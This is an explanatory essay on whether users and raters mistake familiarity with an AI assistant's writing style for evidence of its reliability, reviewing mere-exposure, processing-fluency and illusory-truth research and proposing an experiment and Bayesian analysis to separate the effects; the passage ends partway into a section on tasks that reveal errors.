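# Can familiarity with an AI assistant's style be mistaken for evidence of its trustworthiness?

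## What would it mean to mistake familiarity for trustworthiness?

AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude are programs that answer questions, draft text and give advice in ordinary language. Each has a recognisable style, meaning the features of its output that can change while its claims stay the same, such as tone, phrasing, length and layout. People who use one assistant for months come to know its style well. This familiarity may lead them to trust the assistant more than its accuracy warrants. That possibility matters to psychologists who study repetition, engineers who study how people work with automated machines, and developers who train assistants on human ratings.

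Suppose a bookkeeper has used the same AI assistant every working day for eight months. She asks it how long a customer has to dispute an invoice. Like nearly all its replies, this one gives a one-line answer, then a short list of reasons and a mild caution. She copies the deadline into a letter without checking it. She would have checked the same claim if she had found it on a website she had never visited.

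Someone who sees her accept a familiar-sounding answer without checking it cannot tell from that alone whether she has made a mistake. She may have checked forty such answers in her first months and found them right, in which case she has real evidence and skipping the check is a sensible use of her time. Or she may never have checked any, and the reply convinced her because it sounded like all the others.

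### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, provides the standard definition of trust in automation. It defines trust as the attitude that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". *LLM or Human?* (Akpinar, Avula and colleagues, 2026) applies the same definition to text from language models. The bookkeeper needs trust only because she does not know the deadline and could lose something if the reply is wrong.

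Reliance is behaviour, such as accepting an output, acting on it or leaving it unchecked. Lee and See place trust partway along a chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour, and other pressures also affect what a person does. An operator may trust a machine but have no time to switch it on. The bookkeeper may doubt the reply but send the letter anyway to catch the five o'clock post. A questionnaire about trust and a count of accepted answers therefore measure different things, and one can change without the other.

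An assistant's trustworthiness is how far it deserves to be relied on for a given task, which here depends mostly on its accuracy and its honesty about what it does not know. Calibrated trust rises and falls with the assistant's actual reliability on the task. Lee and See add that good trust is also specific, meaning it distinguishes the functions a system performs well from those it performs badly. Style is a poor guide to that difference, because an assistant may write in the same even tone about the spelling of a common word, where it is nearly always right, and about an obscure point of tax law, where it may not be.

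Over-reliance means accepting output that is wrong, which is not in itself a sign of poor calibration. Someone may know that an assistant gets 95 in 100 routine questions right, and find that checking its answers is more trouble than the occasional error. She will then accept about five wrong answers in every hundred, as she expects to.

### How an assistant comes to have a style

A language model first learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing, and at that stage it can continue almost any style. Developers then train it on example conversations, which narrow its output to one manner of answering, and they usually add standing instructions to every conversation. Ratings shape the style further. Raters, who may be people or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same request and pick the better one. A separate reward model learns from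 these choices to score each answer. The wider the gap between two scores, the more likely raters are to prefer the higher-scoring answer. The developer then adjusts the assistant towards answers that score well. The scores reflect what raters approved of, whatever their reasons. If raters partly favour text because it resembles text they already know, a preference called typicality bias, the reward model can learn that preference along with their judgement of accuracy.

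### The hypothesis

The hypothesis therefore covers raters as well as users. It is that **when accuracy and content are held fixed, more past exposure to a style increases trust in, or approval of, answers in that style.** Two ideas from psychology give reason to expect this. One is the mere-exposure effect, in which people come to like a thing more just by encountering it repeatedly. The other is processing fluency, the ease of taking in something familiar, which people can misread as a sign of truth.

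*Why do we Trust Chatbots?* (Gulati and Oliver, 2026) argues that timely, confident and consistent replies lead users to expect reliability over time, whether or not anyone can verify the system. This is close to mistaking familiarity for trustworthiness, but the consistency it describes covers what a chatbot asserts as well as how it writes. It is a position paper and reports no experiment of its own.

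The hypothesis is that people come to trust an assistant more through repeated exposure to its style. A confident or polished style might also win people over at first meeting, but that would be a separate effect. More trust could help someone who distrusts a reliable assistant by bringing their trust closer to what its accuracy supports. It does harm when people come to trust the assistant more than its accuracy supports.

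### Four other explanations

Several studies report higher trust among people with more experience. Lee and See report that pilots, who were used to automation, trusted and relied on it more than students did. In *From Fixed to Flexible* (2026), 60 people used a chatbot and then rated their trust in it 0.28 points higher than they had earlier rated their trust in AI in general, though the two ratings concern different things. *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025) reports slightly more trust among daily and weekly users of AI writing tools than among occasional ones. In *What Shapes User Trust in ChatGPT?*, Bouyzourn and Birch (2025) surveyed 115 students at the University of Edinburgh. Those who used ChatGPT more than once a week rated their trust at 3.43 out of 5 on average, compared with 2.85 for the rest. Exposure to a style could produce all of these differences, but so could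 four other factors.

A user who checks an assistant's answers and finds them right has good reason to check less. Trust based on such checks rises and falls with the accuracy of the answers. One student whom Bouyzourn and Birch interviewed trusted ChatGPT more after verifying its outputs and finding them "accurate or close enough". Another at first trusted it to gather information, then looked up its references and found that they did not exist.

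Average trust can rise through selection, without anyone changing their mind. Suppose a hundred people try an assistant and the forty who like it least stop using it within a month. The remaining sixty trust it more, on average, than the original hundred did, even if each of them feels the same as on the first day. The people who stay aren't necessarily the ones who got accurate answers. The ethnographic study *AI usage patterns are shaped by perceived gains in human agency* (2026) found that people kept using conversational AI despite its errors when they felt it made them more capable.

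Users may come to trust an assistant more because they get better at using it. They learn how to phrase a request, which details to supply and which tasks to do themselves. The students in Bouyzourn and Birch's study trusted ChatGPT most for coding and summarising, and producing citations was among the tasks they trusted it with least. A user who chooses tasks this way gets more correct answers even if the assistant hasn't changed, so her trust in it should rise. This explanation is plausible but has little direct evidence.

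**Emotional attachment.** Some people grow fond of an assistant and may believe it as they would believe a friend. In *Generative Confidants* (2026), a study of emotional support from generative AI, eleven interviewees described frequent use that became a habit as their trust grew, and one called the AI "a very real companion". *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites a 12-week study of 25 users whose relationships with chatbots generally formed gradually, through continued interaction. Attachment, like familiarity with a style, needs exposure, but it grows out of confiding and comfort, which people don't need in order to recognise a style.

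All four may be influencing the bookkeeper at once, along with familiarity, so watching her for longer would not separate their effects.

### An experiment that would separate them

A two-phase experiment could test whether people mistake familiarity with a style for trustworthiness. Researchers write a set of answers, half of them right, in two styles, A and B, with identical claims in each. They then randomly assign people to read the answers in either A or B for several weeks. Participants cannot judge the answers for themselves, and nobody tells them which are correct. In the second phase, everyone sees new answers, right and wrong, in both styles, and the researchers count how often people accept right and wrong answers in each style.

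Write a(X, Y) for the share of answers in style Y that people accept after exposure to style X. The familiarity effect is then

F = ½ × [ a(A, A) − a(B, A) + a(B, B) − a(A, B) ].

Each subtraction compares the two groups on the same style, so how persuasive that style is at first sight doesn't affect the result. Averaging the two differences removes any general difference in credulity between the groups. The researchers would calculate F separately for right and wrong answers, because only a rise on wrong answers increases over-reliance.

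Random assignment controls for selection, provided that the researchers also follow up with people who quit. Because half the answers are wrong and participants get no feedback, they have no good track record to learn from. They might still assume that most answers were correct, and another group could test for that by reading only wrong answers, also without feedback. If this group also grew more accepting of the style, a real record of accuracy could not be the cause, but a mistaken belief in one still could be.

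Participants don't write requests or choose tasks, so skill can have little effect. They could get better at reading a particular layout, but that should help them tell right answers from wrong ones, so they would accept more of the right answers and fewer of the wrong ones. A bias from exposure should make them accept more of both.

Attachment is the hardest to exclude. The researchers could limit it by using dry factual questions and banning personal conversation, and they could ask participants how close they felt to the assistant. But mere exposure produces liking, so at some point a mild fondness for a voice and familiarity with it become hard to tell apart.

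### The partial tests

No study of text-based assistants appears to have run this design in full. The evidence comes from tests that each lack at least one part of it.

The closest test with an AI system varies accuracy and feedback but not style. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), undergraduates answered 30 reasoning questions and then discussed five of them with a chatbot that ran on GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model since withdrawn. Over the first four conversations, the chatbot argued for the right answer always, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the student. When students learned the correct answer after each conversation, 95% adopted the chatbot's view in the fifth if it had always been right, and 61% did if it had always been wrong. In a second experiment, without feedback, the figures were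 90% and 89%.

A third experiment randomly assigned students to receive feedback or not. It ended with a question that each student had confidently answered correctly, and the chatbot argued for a wrong answer. With feedback, a chatbot that had always been right talked 67% of students out of the right answer, compared with 21% for one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance.

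People in these experiments learned from a track record when they could see one. There was no sign that exposure alone increased trust. In the second experiment, acceptance was high from the start and showed no systematic change from one conversation to the next. But this is a weak test of familiarity, because five short conversations are far less exposure than eight months of daily use, and acceptance near 90% had little room to rise. Students may also have already been familiar with how chatbots write. The effect of that familiarity would then appear as high trust in the first conversation, and the design could not separate it from the effect of the technology's reputation.

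Research on accents comes closer to the ideal design. Barlow, Beardsley and colleagues (2024), in *The effects of exposure and explicit stereotypes on veracity judgments*, describe a 2021 experiment in which Boduch-Grabka and Lev-Ari randomly assigned 220 native English speakers to hear eight stories in either British or Polish accents. Everyone then rated 50 trivia statements, half of them true, in both accents, on a scale from 0 (false) to 100 (true). Polish-accented statements averaged 43.8 among listeners who had heard the Polish-accented stories and 38.2 among those who had heard the British ones. British-accented statements averaged 60.5 after British stories and 58.0 after Polish ones. Using these ratings instead of acceptance rates in the formula above gives a familiarity effect of about 4 points.

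Barlow and colleagues repeated the experiment with 216 listeners and found no effect, with all four averages between 53 and 55. But their listeners understood the Polish accent equally well whichever stories they had heard. In the 2021 experiment, exposure came with a large gain in comprehension. If exposure works by making speech easier to follow, the later group had no difficulty for it to reduce. The same may be true of an assistant's prose, which most people can read easily from the first day.

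Repeating claims can also make their source seem more credible. *Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (Mattavelli, Brambilla and Unkelbach, 2025) reports four experiments in which people saw repeated and unrepeated statements from different sources. In one, participants then judged new statements and gave more credence to those from sources they associated with repetition. The largest experiment, with 435 participants, found a gain in credibility, but one of the other three did not. These experiments repeated the content of the statements, which the hypothesis about style holds fixed.

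The clearest effect of exposure to a source comes from a study of faces. In *Prior Source Exposure and Persuasion*, Weisbuch, Mackie and Garcia-Marques (2003) showed women students a series of photographs. Some students saw the woman whose essay they would read later, either four times for a full second or four times for 23 milliseconds, too briefly to notice. The essay argued for higher taxes to repair freeways. Agreement averaged 3.37 on a seven-point scale among students who had never seen her, 4.18 among those who had seen her openly and 4.19 among those who had seen her subliminally. The gain did not depend on whether her arguments were strong or weak. A track record or a relationship cannot easily explain it, because she had neither with the students, and chance decided who saw her face. Still, the study could not measure over-reliance, because a tax policy has no correct answer, and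 it tested faces rather than prose style. In a second experiment, open exposure made her more persuasive only when nothing prompted the students to recall it, so the effect may not apply to the bookkeeper, who already knows that she has read this voice before.

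## Why does repetition make things seem more likeable and more true?

The freeway experiment by Weisbuch and colleagues is part of a line of research based largely on Zajonc's *Attitudinal Effects of Mere Exposure* (1968). Zajonc proposed that repeated exposure to something is enough to make people like it more, even without a reward or new information.

### Zajonc's experiments

Zajonc began with correlations between how common things are and how much people like them. He gave students 154 pairs of opposites, such as "friend" and "enemy", and in 126 of them most students preferred the word that was more common in print. High-school students also liked flowers with common names, such as roses, more than flowers with rare ones, such as cowslips. These correlations do not show which causes the other. As Zajonc pointed out, there may be many roses because people like roses. Similarly, surveys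 find that frequent users of ChatGPT trust it more, but they may use it often because they already trust it.

Zajonc therefore controlled the exposures himself. An experimenter showed 72 people, one at a time, cards with invented seven-letter words such as "afworbu", each for about two seconds, and said each word aloud for them to repeat. Two words never appeared, and the others appeared once, twice, five, ten or 25 times. Afterwards the experimenter said that the words were Turkish adjectives and asked people to guess whether each meant something bad or good, on a scale from 0 to 6. Zajonc rotated the words between groups, so that every word appeared 25 times for some people and not at all for others. Each of the 12 words got a better average rating from people who had seen it at least five times than from people who had seen it at most twice.

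Practice saying the words might have caused this effect, because a word that is easier to say may sound nicer. Zajonc repeated the experiment with characters that looked Chinese, which people only looked at, and found the effect for 11 of the 12 characters. He then showed people yearbook photographs of male students and asked how much they might like each man. People rated nine of the 12 faces as more likeable after more exposures.

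Ratings of the words and characters rose roughly with the logarithm of the number of exposures, so going from one exposure to ten would raise them about as much as going from ten to a hundred. Zajonc used this to explain why Amster and Glasman found no effect when they repeated ordinary English words. Ten more exposures would barely change someone's rating of a word they had already seen a thousand times. If the same holds for an assistant's style, most of any effect would come early, and a study comparing people after eight and nine months of use would find almost no difference.

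### How large the effect is, and when it fades

*Exposure and Affect* (Bornstein, 1989) pooled two decades of experiments. The average correlation between exposure and liking was 0.26, so exposure accounted for about 7% of the variation in ratings. The effect was strongest when people saw unfamiliar things briefly, and it usually peaked within 10 to 20 presentations.

A later meta-analysis combined 268 curves from 81 articles and found that liking tends to climb with repetition, level off and then fall. This pattern appeared for things people see but not for things they hear. *The Mere Exposure Effect in the Domain of Haptics* summarises an old explanation in which two processes compete. People like a thing more as they get used to it, but they also tire of it, and they do so sooner if it is simple than if it is complex.

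Variations on one pattern can become tiresome too. In *Melodic contour supersedes short-term statistical learning in expressive accentuation*, people listened for 15 to 20 minutes to melodies that followed one simple set of rules. Many of the melodies sounded alike, and listeners rated them less pleasant as the session went on. Users may similarly tire of an assistant that lays out every reply in the same way. A chatbot's appeal can decline over a month of use, though users who grow bored with it may still trust it.

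Some studies have found no effect. The Psychologist, the magazine of the British Psychological Society, describes one in which repeated exposure to faces did not increase liking. The researchers suggested that people may be reluctant to say they like or dislike someone based on a face alone. Zajonc's least consistent result also came from faces, which is a reason to be somewhat cautious about the persuasive face in the freeway experiment.

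### The fluency account

One explanation is processing fluency, the ease with which we take something in. Someone seeing an invented word for the tenth time reads it faster than she did at first, because the earlier encounters left a trace in her memory. This ease feels slightly pleasant, but she doesn't know that repetition caused the feeling, so she attributes it to whatever she is judging. When she decides how much she likes the word, she counts the feeling in its favour. When she judges whether a repeated statement is true, she may take the same ease as a sign of truth.

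In *Processing Fluency and Aesthetic Pleasure*, Reber, Schwarz and Winkielman (2004) conclude from a review of experiments that people reliably judge things more favourably when those things are easy to process. If this explains the mere-exposure effect, they argue, then anything else that eases processing should have a similar effect, even without repetition. Some evidence supports this prediction. People tended to rate Zajonc's invented words more favourably the easier the words were to pronounce, with a correlation of 0.46. People also judge a claim truer when it is attributed to someone with an easily pronounced name. By the same reasoning, a clear layout could make an answer more convincing at first sight.

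The account also predicts that repetition will matter less to people who notice why something feels easy, because they can discount the feeling. Bornstein's meta-analysis fits this prediction. He found that the effect was smaller when people were better at recognising what they had already seen, as Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc report in *Subliminal Mere Exposure* (2000). Two laboratory experiments also found a larger effect for images that people saw for 5 milliseconds than for images they saw for 500 milliseconds.

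Other results don't fit. In *The mere exposure effect for stimuli presented below recognition threshold*, Fox and Burns found no gain in liking, across three experiments, for things people failed to recognise. An earlier study by Monahan, Murphy and Zajonc found that repetition increased liking equally whether the exposures were short or long. On balance, the evidence suggests that people discount ease when they can see its source, but the question is not settled.

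The bookkeeper recognises her assistant's voice, but to discount its influence she would also have to suspect that it is affecting how she judges the deadline, and she has little reason to wonder about that while she writes a letter. Expectations may also matter, since Willems and Van der Linden (2006) suggest that they can change how the pleasure of easy processing affects people's stated preferences. If so, someone who expects an assistant's prose to read smoothly may conclude nothing from its smoothness.

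### What fluency leaves unexplained

Monahan and colleagues found that repetition affects people's mood as well as their response to the repeated thing. They flashed Chinese characters at 74 students for five thousandths of a second each. One group saw 25 different characters once each, and the other saw five characters five times each. Students then chose the face that best matched their mood from a row of five, from neutral (1) to smiling (5). The average was 2.75 for students who saw repeated characters and 2.26 for those who didn't.

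A second study, with 205 students, found that repetition increased liking even for unrelated images. Students who had repeatedly seen characters also gave higher ratings to polygons, and those who had repeatedly seen polygons gave higher ratings to characters. Practice in processing one kind of image should not make a quite different kind easier to process. Monahan and colleagues concluded that fluency may be enough to produce the effect but is not necessary for it.

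A better overall mood could make someone more accepting of everything she reads. It would not favour one style over another, so it would cancel out of the familiarity effect F in the ideal experiment.

Zajonc preferred an explanation based on safety. He argued that people and animals are wary of new things and relax when nothing bad follows. In a 1968 experiment, he measured the electrical conductance of people's skin, which rises with arousal, while they looked at invented words. The response to a word shrank as it was repeated and levelled off after seven or eight showings. In *Mere Exposure* (2001), he rejected fluency as an explanation and compared the effect to conditioning in which the absence of harm takes the place of a reward.

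On this view, the assistant's voice comes to feel safe because the bookkeeper sends letter after letter and sees nothing go wrong. That makes mere exposure harder to separate from a track record. An error that nobody reports to her feels the same as a correct answer, so the voice could come to feel safe whether or not the deadlines were right.

Other proposals are that repetition makes things stand out from their surroundings, or that people reason that common things are usually harmless. The effect may also depend on what people do with the repeated thing. *Mental Rehearsal Increases Liking for Repeatedly Exposed Stimuli* (Kirby, 2014) found that people liked it more when they rehearsed it mentally. The bookkeeper reads replies closely and copies from them, which involves much more than glancing at a card for two seconds.

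### The illusory truth effect

All of these experiments measured liking, mood or arousal, but Hasher and colleagues showed in 1977 that repetition also affects belief. College students rated 60 plausible statements on a seven-point scale of truth in each of three sessions, held two weeks apart. Twenty statements appeared in every session, and the other forty were new each time. The average rating of the repeated statements rose from 4.2 to 4.6 to 4.7, while ratings of the new ones held steady. Bouleimen, Pagan and Hannák (2026) note in *Illusory Truth or Mere Exposure* that ratings rose for both true and false statements, so repetition increased belief without improving people's ability to tell true from false.

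Knowing the right answer does not fully protect people from the effect of repetition. In 2015, Fazio and colleagues tested statements that contradicted common knowledge, such as one that called the short pleated skirt worn by Scots a sari. Repetition made such statements seem truer even to people who gave the correct answer when asked. In a 1979 experiment, participants rated repeated statements as truer even after researchers told them that these were no more likely to be true than new ones. These are shifts in average ratings and do not mean that most people came to believe something they knew to be false.

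Bouleimen and colleagues point out that most such studies ask only about truth. If repetition made a statement seem more interesting and important by the same amount, the cause could be a general positive effect of familiarity rather than one specific to truth. To separate these possibilities, they had four language models each play a social media user and scroll through five short feeds that all contained the same statement. Each model then rated that statement and three new ones for truth, importance, sentiment or interest.

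Each of the four models responded differently to repetition. It affected Gemma-3-4b-it's ratings of truth specifically, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct rated repeated statements higher on every scale. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct rated repeated statements slightly higher for truth but lower on the other scales. GPT-5-nano's truth ratings did not change, and it was mildly sceptical of repeated content. These are small models, and the repetition occurred within one session, so the results are only weak evidence about people. They do show that a model standing in for a human rater may not share a human bias. Researchers could use the same method with people to test whether a familiar style makes an answer seem truer or just better in every respect.

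### New content in a familiar style

In illusory truth experiments, participants see the same claim again. The bookkeeper usually reads a new claim in a style she has seen hundreds of times. Repetition can explain her trust only if its effects carry over to new content that shares only a pattern with what she has read before.

Gordon and Holyoak (1983), in *Implicit Learning and Generalization of the "Mere Exposure" Effect*, tested whether seeing some things repeatedly makes people like new things that resemble them. They made strings of letters using rules about which letters could follow which. The rules allowed XXRR, for example, but not XMRX. Thirty-six students looked at 16 strings that followed the rules, five times each, without being told about the rules. They then rated how much they liked 24 new strings on a seven-point scale. New strings that followed the rules averaged 4.29, and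 new strings that broke them averaged 3.89. Among 22 students who had not seen the first set, the averages were 3.54 and 3.67 respectively, a difference that could be due to chance.

An assistant's style resembles such a grammar. The bookkeeper may be unable to list its rules, but she can feel that a one-line answer, a short list of reasons and a mild caution belong together, whatever the subject. Gordon and Holyoak's students had learned something real about the pattern, because when they were later told that there were rules, they did better than chance at identifying which strings followed them. The bookkeeper may likewise be right that a reply sounds like her assistant, but she would be wrong to treat that as a reason to believe the deadline.

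Gordon and Holyoak's other experiment used grids of 100 blue and orange squares. Some people saw an original pattern repeatedly, while others saw only altered versions of it, with a few squares changed each time. Everyone then rated the original and new versions with up to half the squares changed. Liking fell steadily as more squares changed. People who had seen only altered versions liked the original as much as people who had already seen it 20 or 40 times. Familiarity with an assistant's style could therefore increase a user's liking for a new reply as much as for one they have already read.

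However, the effect was fragile. A preliminary study that used only one original pattern found no exposure effect. In pilot tests, the effect also disappeared when people had to rate more than about ten grids. These conditions are very different from those of a user who reads dozens of replies a day.

*Implicit structured sequence learning* (Folia and Petersson, 2014) found a larger effect after more exposure. On five consecutive days, 32 Dutch students saw 100 letter sequences that followed a grammar and typed each one from memory. Before the first session and after the last, they said whether they liked or disliked sequences they had never seen. At first, their choices were unrelated to the grammar. On the fifth day, they liked 62% to 73% of the sequences that followed the grammar and 34% to 41% of those that broke it.

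The higher figure in each range is for sequences with many short runs of letters that had been common in training, so familiar fragments and familiar structure both increased liking. An assistant's stock phrases and its usual order of points might each separately make people like it more. Part of the gap arose because students came to like rule-breaking sequences less than they had on the first day, so the gap overstates how much the familiar kind gained. When people can only answer "like" or "dislike", a growing preference for one kind of sequence may lower their ratings of the other.

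Whether liking carries over to new items also seems to depend on how familiar their symbols are. In four experiments with artificial grammars, people preferred new items that followed the rules only when the symbols were already very familiar to them. With moderately familiar symbols, they preferred the exact items they had seen but not new ones of the same kind. With very unfamiliar symbols, they showed neither preference. An assistant's style meets the familiarity condition because it uses ordinary words, which readers already know well.

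Monahan and colleagues' second study shows that liking can spread to new images of the same kind, even when people can't make out the images they are first shown. On a five-point scale, students' average liking was 3.03 for images from the exposure phase, 2.94 for new images of the same kind and 2.56 for images of a different kind. The difference between old images and new ones of the same kind could be due to chance.

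### Liking, belief and trust

Liking for a familiar pattern carries over to new examples of it. But the letter strings and coloured grids in these experiments were neither right nor wrong, and nobody had to rely on them. Liking something, believing a statement and trusting its source can occur separately. A reader can enjoy a columnist's voice but doubt the figures in the column, and someone can believe a repeated claim without remembering who made it. Trust in a source extends to claims it has not yet made, which is why it matters so much for an assistant that answers new questions every day.

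If ease drives both liking and belief, a familiar style should also make new claims seem truer. Few experiments have tested this. The closest are the accent experiments, which paired a familiar manner of speaking with new trivia statements, but their results conflict.

If exposure works only by making text easier to read, it can have little effect on prose that is easy from the start. Zajonc's explanation doesn't have this limit, so a voice could keep feeling safer for some time after it becomes perfectly easy to read.

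### An experiment with chatbots and search engines

*Consumer Responses to Generative AI Chatbots Versus Search Engines for Product Evaluation* (2025) applies the mere-exposure effect directly to AI. Researchers at Pace University asked students to imagine that they had typed "buy a laptop". They randomly assigned each student to see three laptops, with prices and pictures, either as search engine results or as a chatbot's reply that began with a friendly introduction. The product information was the same in both. The researchers excluded students who had paid little attention, which left 211.

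Students who saw the search engine layout were more willing to search the same way again (an average of 3.50 out of 5, against 3.24 for the chatbot layout). They were also more willing to give the company personal and financial information (3.01 against 2.71), and they rated the results as more familiar. In a statistical model, familiarity accounted for about 0.13 points of the difference in preference. Students found the two layouts equally readable, so readability is unlikely to explain these differences.

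But the researchers randomly assigned only the layout and measured familiarity afterward. Students may have called the search results familiar because they liked them, or some other feature of the layout may have increased both ratings. The reported familiarity averages, 5.58 and 5.13, also exceed the 1-to-5 scale the article describes. Each student saw one page once, whereas a test of mere exposure would have to vary how often people saw a layout before they rated it.

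Students in the experiment also rated how biased the results seemed, which is a measure closer to trust than their preference for one tool. They rated the results from the chatbot, the less familiar tool, as less biased, at 2.28 on a five-point scale compared with 2.54 for the search engine's. The researchers suggest that people know search engines carry advertising and are less alert to commercial motives in a chatbot. They did not test that explanation, but if it is right, the students had learned a reason to doubt search engines from long experience with them.

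## When is familiarity good evidence that a source is reliable?

The students in the laptop experiment may have been right to rely on their long experience. Some psychologists go further and defend favouring whatever comes easily to mind. They argue that people who do this are often using real information about the world, even when they can't say where they got it.

### The fluency heuristic

In 2005, Schooler and Hertwig described the fluency heuristic, a rule of thumb for guessing from little information which of two things is larger, richer or more successful. A person who recognises both names guesses that the one she recognises faster ranks higher. For example, a Swiss student who recognises Chicago at once and Tulsa after a moment would guess that Chicago has more people.

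How quickly people recognize a city's name can provide some evidence of the city's size. Newspapers mention large cities more often than small ones, and frequent mentions make a name quicker to retrieve from memory.

Hertwig, Herzog and colleagues (2008), in *Fluency Heuristic*, measured how well the speed of recognising a name predicts its rank. They timed 160 students in Basel as they judged whether they had heard of various American cities, German companies, music artists, athletes and billionaires. The researchers then compared the ranks of every pair of names that a student had recognised at speeds at least a tenth of a second apart. The city that a student recognised faster had the larger population in 66% of pairs. For companies, ranked by revenue, and music artists, ranked by record sales, the figure was 58%. Guessing would give 50%. The researchers admit that one would hesitate to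 rely on such accuracy for a task like picking mushrooms.

People's guesses fit the rule fairly well. In another of the experiments, students in Berlin picked the faster name in 74% of city pairs, 63% of company pairs and 68% of artist pairs. Someone who ignored speed but knew a little about the subject would agree with the rule in 52% to 59% of pairs by coincidence.

The students might still have chosen those names because they knew more about the cities. To isolate the effect of speed, Hertwig and colleagues first had 50 students say whether each city name on a list had an even or odd number of syllables, a task that gave them no information about population. The students then guessed which of two cities was larger, and in 55% of pairs they chose the one whose syllables they had counted.

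The same habit therefore helped students with names they knew from ordinary life and misled them about names from the syllable task. A city's size affects how often people come across its name in ordinary life, but the researchers decided how often students came across names in the experiment. Fluency can be "high for the wrong reasons", as Hertwig and colleagues put it. Familiarity with a source is evidence of its accuracy only if exposure and accuracy are correlated in the person's environment.

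The bookkeeper may use her assistant every day because her employer bought a licence and the window is already open, and neither reason depends on the assistant's accuracy. If she had tried three assistants and kept the one that made the fewest mistakes, her familiarity with its voice would be some evidence that it was reliable. Popularity may also be evidence, since a widely used assistant may have won its users by being good. But such evidence could only help her choose between assistants, not tell one assistant's right answers from its wrong ones.

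### When ease tracks truth

Reber and Unkelbach (2010), in *The Epistemic Status of Processing Fluency as Source for Judgments of Truth*, make a similar argument about statements. They borrow a standard from the philosopher Alvin Goldman, who held that a belief is justified if it comes from a reliable process. They count a process as reliable if it gives the right answer more than half the time. By Bayes' theorem, the probability that a statement is true, given that it feels fluent, is

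P(true | fluent) = P(fluent | true) × P(true) / [ P(fluent | true) × P(true) + P(fluent | false) × P(false) ].

Here P(true) is the share of true statements among those the person has already seen or heard. Reber and Unkelbach assume that repetition makes false statements feel as easy to process as true ones. The fluency terms then cancel, and the probability that a fluent statement is true equals P(true). On this account, people who treat ease of processing as a sign of truth do better than chance if most of the statements they have seen or heard are true.

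Suppose that 90% of the statements someone has come across are true, and that she judges 60% of both the true and the false ones to be true because they feel easy to process. She is right about 0.9 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 58% of them. The 60% is rounded from an experiment in which students judged 59% of repeated statements true.

The cancellation also exposes a weakness in the argument. If true and false statements feel equally easy, people can't use ease to tell which familiar statements are false. The person in the example would be right 90% of the time if she believed every familiar statement. That accuracy comes from living among mostly honest speakers, and her feeling of ease doesn't improve it.

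A reviewer of the paper showed that whether a fluent statement is probably true depends on which statements one counts. Suppose that only one in 1,000 of all possible statements is true, and that a true statement has a one-in-three chance of feeling fluent while a false one has a one-in-1,000 chance. A fluent statement is then about 250 times more likely to be true than a statement picked at random, but its chance of being true is still only about one in four.

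Reber and Unkelbach give several reasons to think that most statements people come across are true. Speakers usually say what they believe. The height of the Great Pyramid also has only one correct figure but countless wrong ones, so people should hear the correct one repeated more often. Reber and Unkelbach concede that there is little direct evidence. Greifeneder, Bless and Scholl (2013) add the evolutionary argument that people would hardly have come to rely on fluency so often if it generally misled them. But even if relying on fluency served people well among neighbours, it could still mislead them when they deal with advertisers. Reber and Unkelbach make exceptions for marketing and political campaigns, where someone chooses what to repeat for their own purposes.

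People can also learn to distrust statements that feel easy to process. In a 2007 experiment, Unkelbach showed participants statements that they knew to be true or false, in colours that were easy or hard to read. When all the easy-to-read statements were false, participants later judged new statements less likely to be true if they were easy to read. They applied the same lesson to statements that felt easy because they had been repeated. *Repetition Increases both the Perceived Truth and Fakeness of Information* reports that repetition can also make information seem more fake, and favours an ecological explanation of such effects. A user might similarly come to distrust an assistant's voice, but only if she repeatedly noticed its errors.

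All of this concerns statements that people have met before. New statements that resemble old ones may also feel easy to process, but Reber and Unkelbach point out that a false statement can have the same structure as true ones. They found no research on whether such a resemblance predicts truth, and left the question open. An assistant's new answers resemble its earlier ones in this way when they share a familiar style.

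### What can a user learn from answers she doesn't check?

Suppose an assistant is right either 95% or 75% of the time on some kind of question, and a user thinks the two equally likely. Suppose also that one error does not make another more or less likely. By Bayes' rule, the probability that she has the better assistant is

P(95% accurate | what she observes) = p₉₅ / (p₉₅ + p₇₅),

where p₉₅ is the chance of observing what she did if the assistant is 95% accurate, and p₇₅ is the chance if it is 75% accurate.

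| What the user observes | p₉₅ | p₇₅ | Probability that the assistant is 95% accurate |
|---|---|---|---|
| She reads 20 answers, checks none and finds the voice familiar | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| She checks 10 answers and all are right | 0.599 | 0.056 | 91% |
| She checks 10 answers and one is wrong | 0.315 | 0.188 | 63% |
| She would notice a fifth of errors, and notices none in 20 answers | 0.818 | 0.358 | 70% |
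| She would notice a twentieth of errors, and notices none in 20 answers | 0.951 | 0.778 | 55% |

After 20 answers the voice will feel familiar whichever assistant she has, so the feeling doesn't change the 50% probability that she has the better one. She learns much more from ten successful checks, because the better assistant has a 0.95¹⁰ = 0.599 chance of passing all ten, compared with 0.75¹⁰ = 0.056 for the worse one.

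A user who never looks anything up may still catch some errors, perhaps because an answer contradicts something she knows. If she notices a fifth of them, she will see an error in one of every 100 answers from the better assistant and five of every 100 from the worse one. Twenty answers without a visible error are modest evidence that she has the better assistant, and raise her confidence in that to 70%.

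This evidence is weaker if the assistant's style makes errors harder to spot. The confidence it supports falls to 55% if she would notice only one error in 20, and to 50% if she would notice none. She may also overestimate how many she notices. If she believes she would catch one error in five but would really catch one in 20, she will feel 70% sure when her experience supports only 55%. Familiarity might widen this gap if a style that feels safe also makes her feel alert to the assistant's mistakes, though no study here tests that.

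Long use can provide evidence of reliability even when a user misses most errors. A user who notices only one error in 20, and has noticed nothing wrong in 200 answers, reaches 88% confidence that the assistant is reliable. Eight months of daily use could therefore give the bookkeeper evidence even if she rarely checks, provided that she has some chance of noticing the errors that matter and nobody has changed the underlying model.

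But she should not treat her continued use of the assistant as a further reason to trust it. If she still uses it because she has noticed no errors, she has already counted that evidence. In the 70% case, noticing no errors multiplies the odds in favour of the better assistant by about 2.3. Counting her continued use as equally strong evidence would multiply them by 2.3 again, wrongly raising her confidence to 84%. If she has forgotten the individual answers, she can reasonably use her habit as evidence in their place, as long as she counts it only once.

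### Tasks that reveal errors and tasks that hide them

The number of errors a user notices depends heavily on the task. If she asks for a short program and it crashes, she knows at once that something is wrong. After a few weeks of running the assistant's code, she has a track record for it, even if she never set out to test it. But this record covers only what running the code reveals, and a program that adds up the wrong column can still run smoothly.

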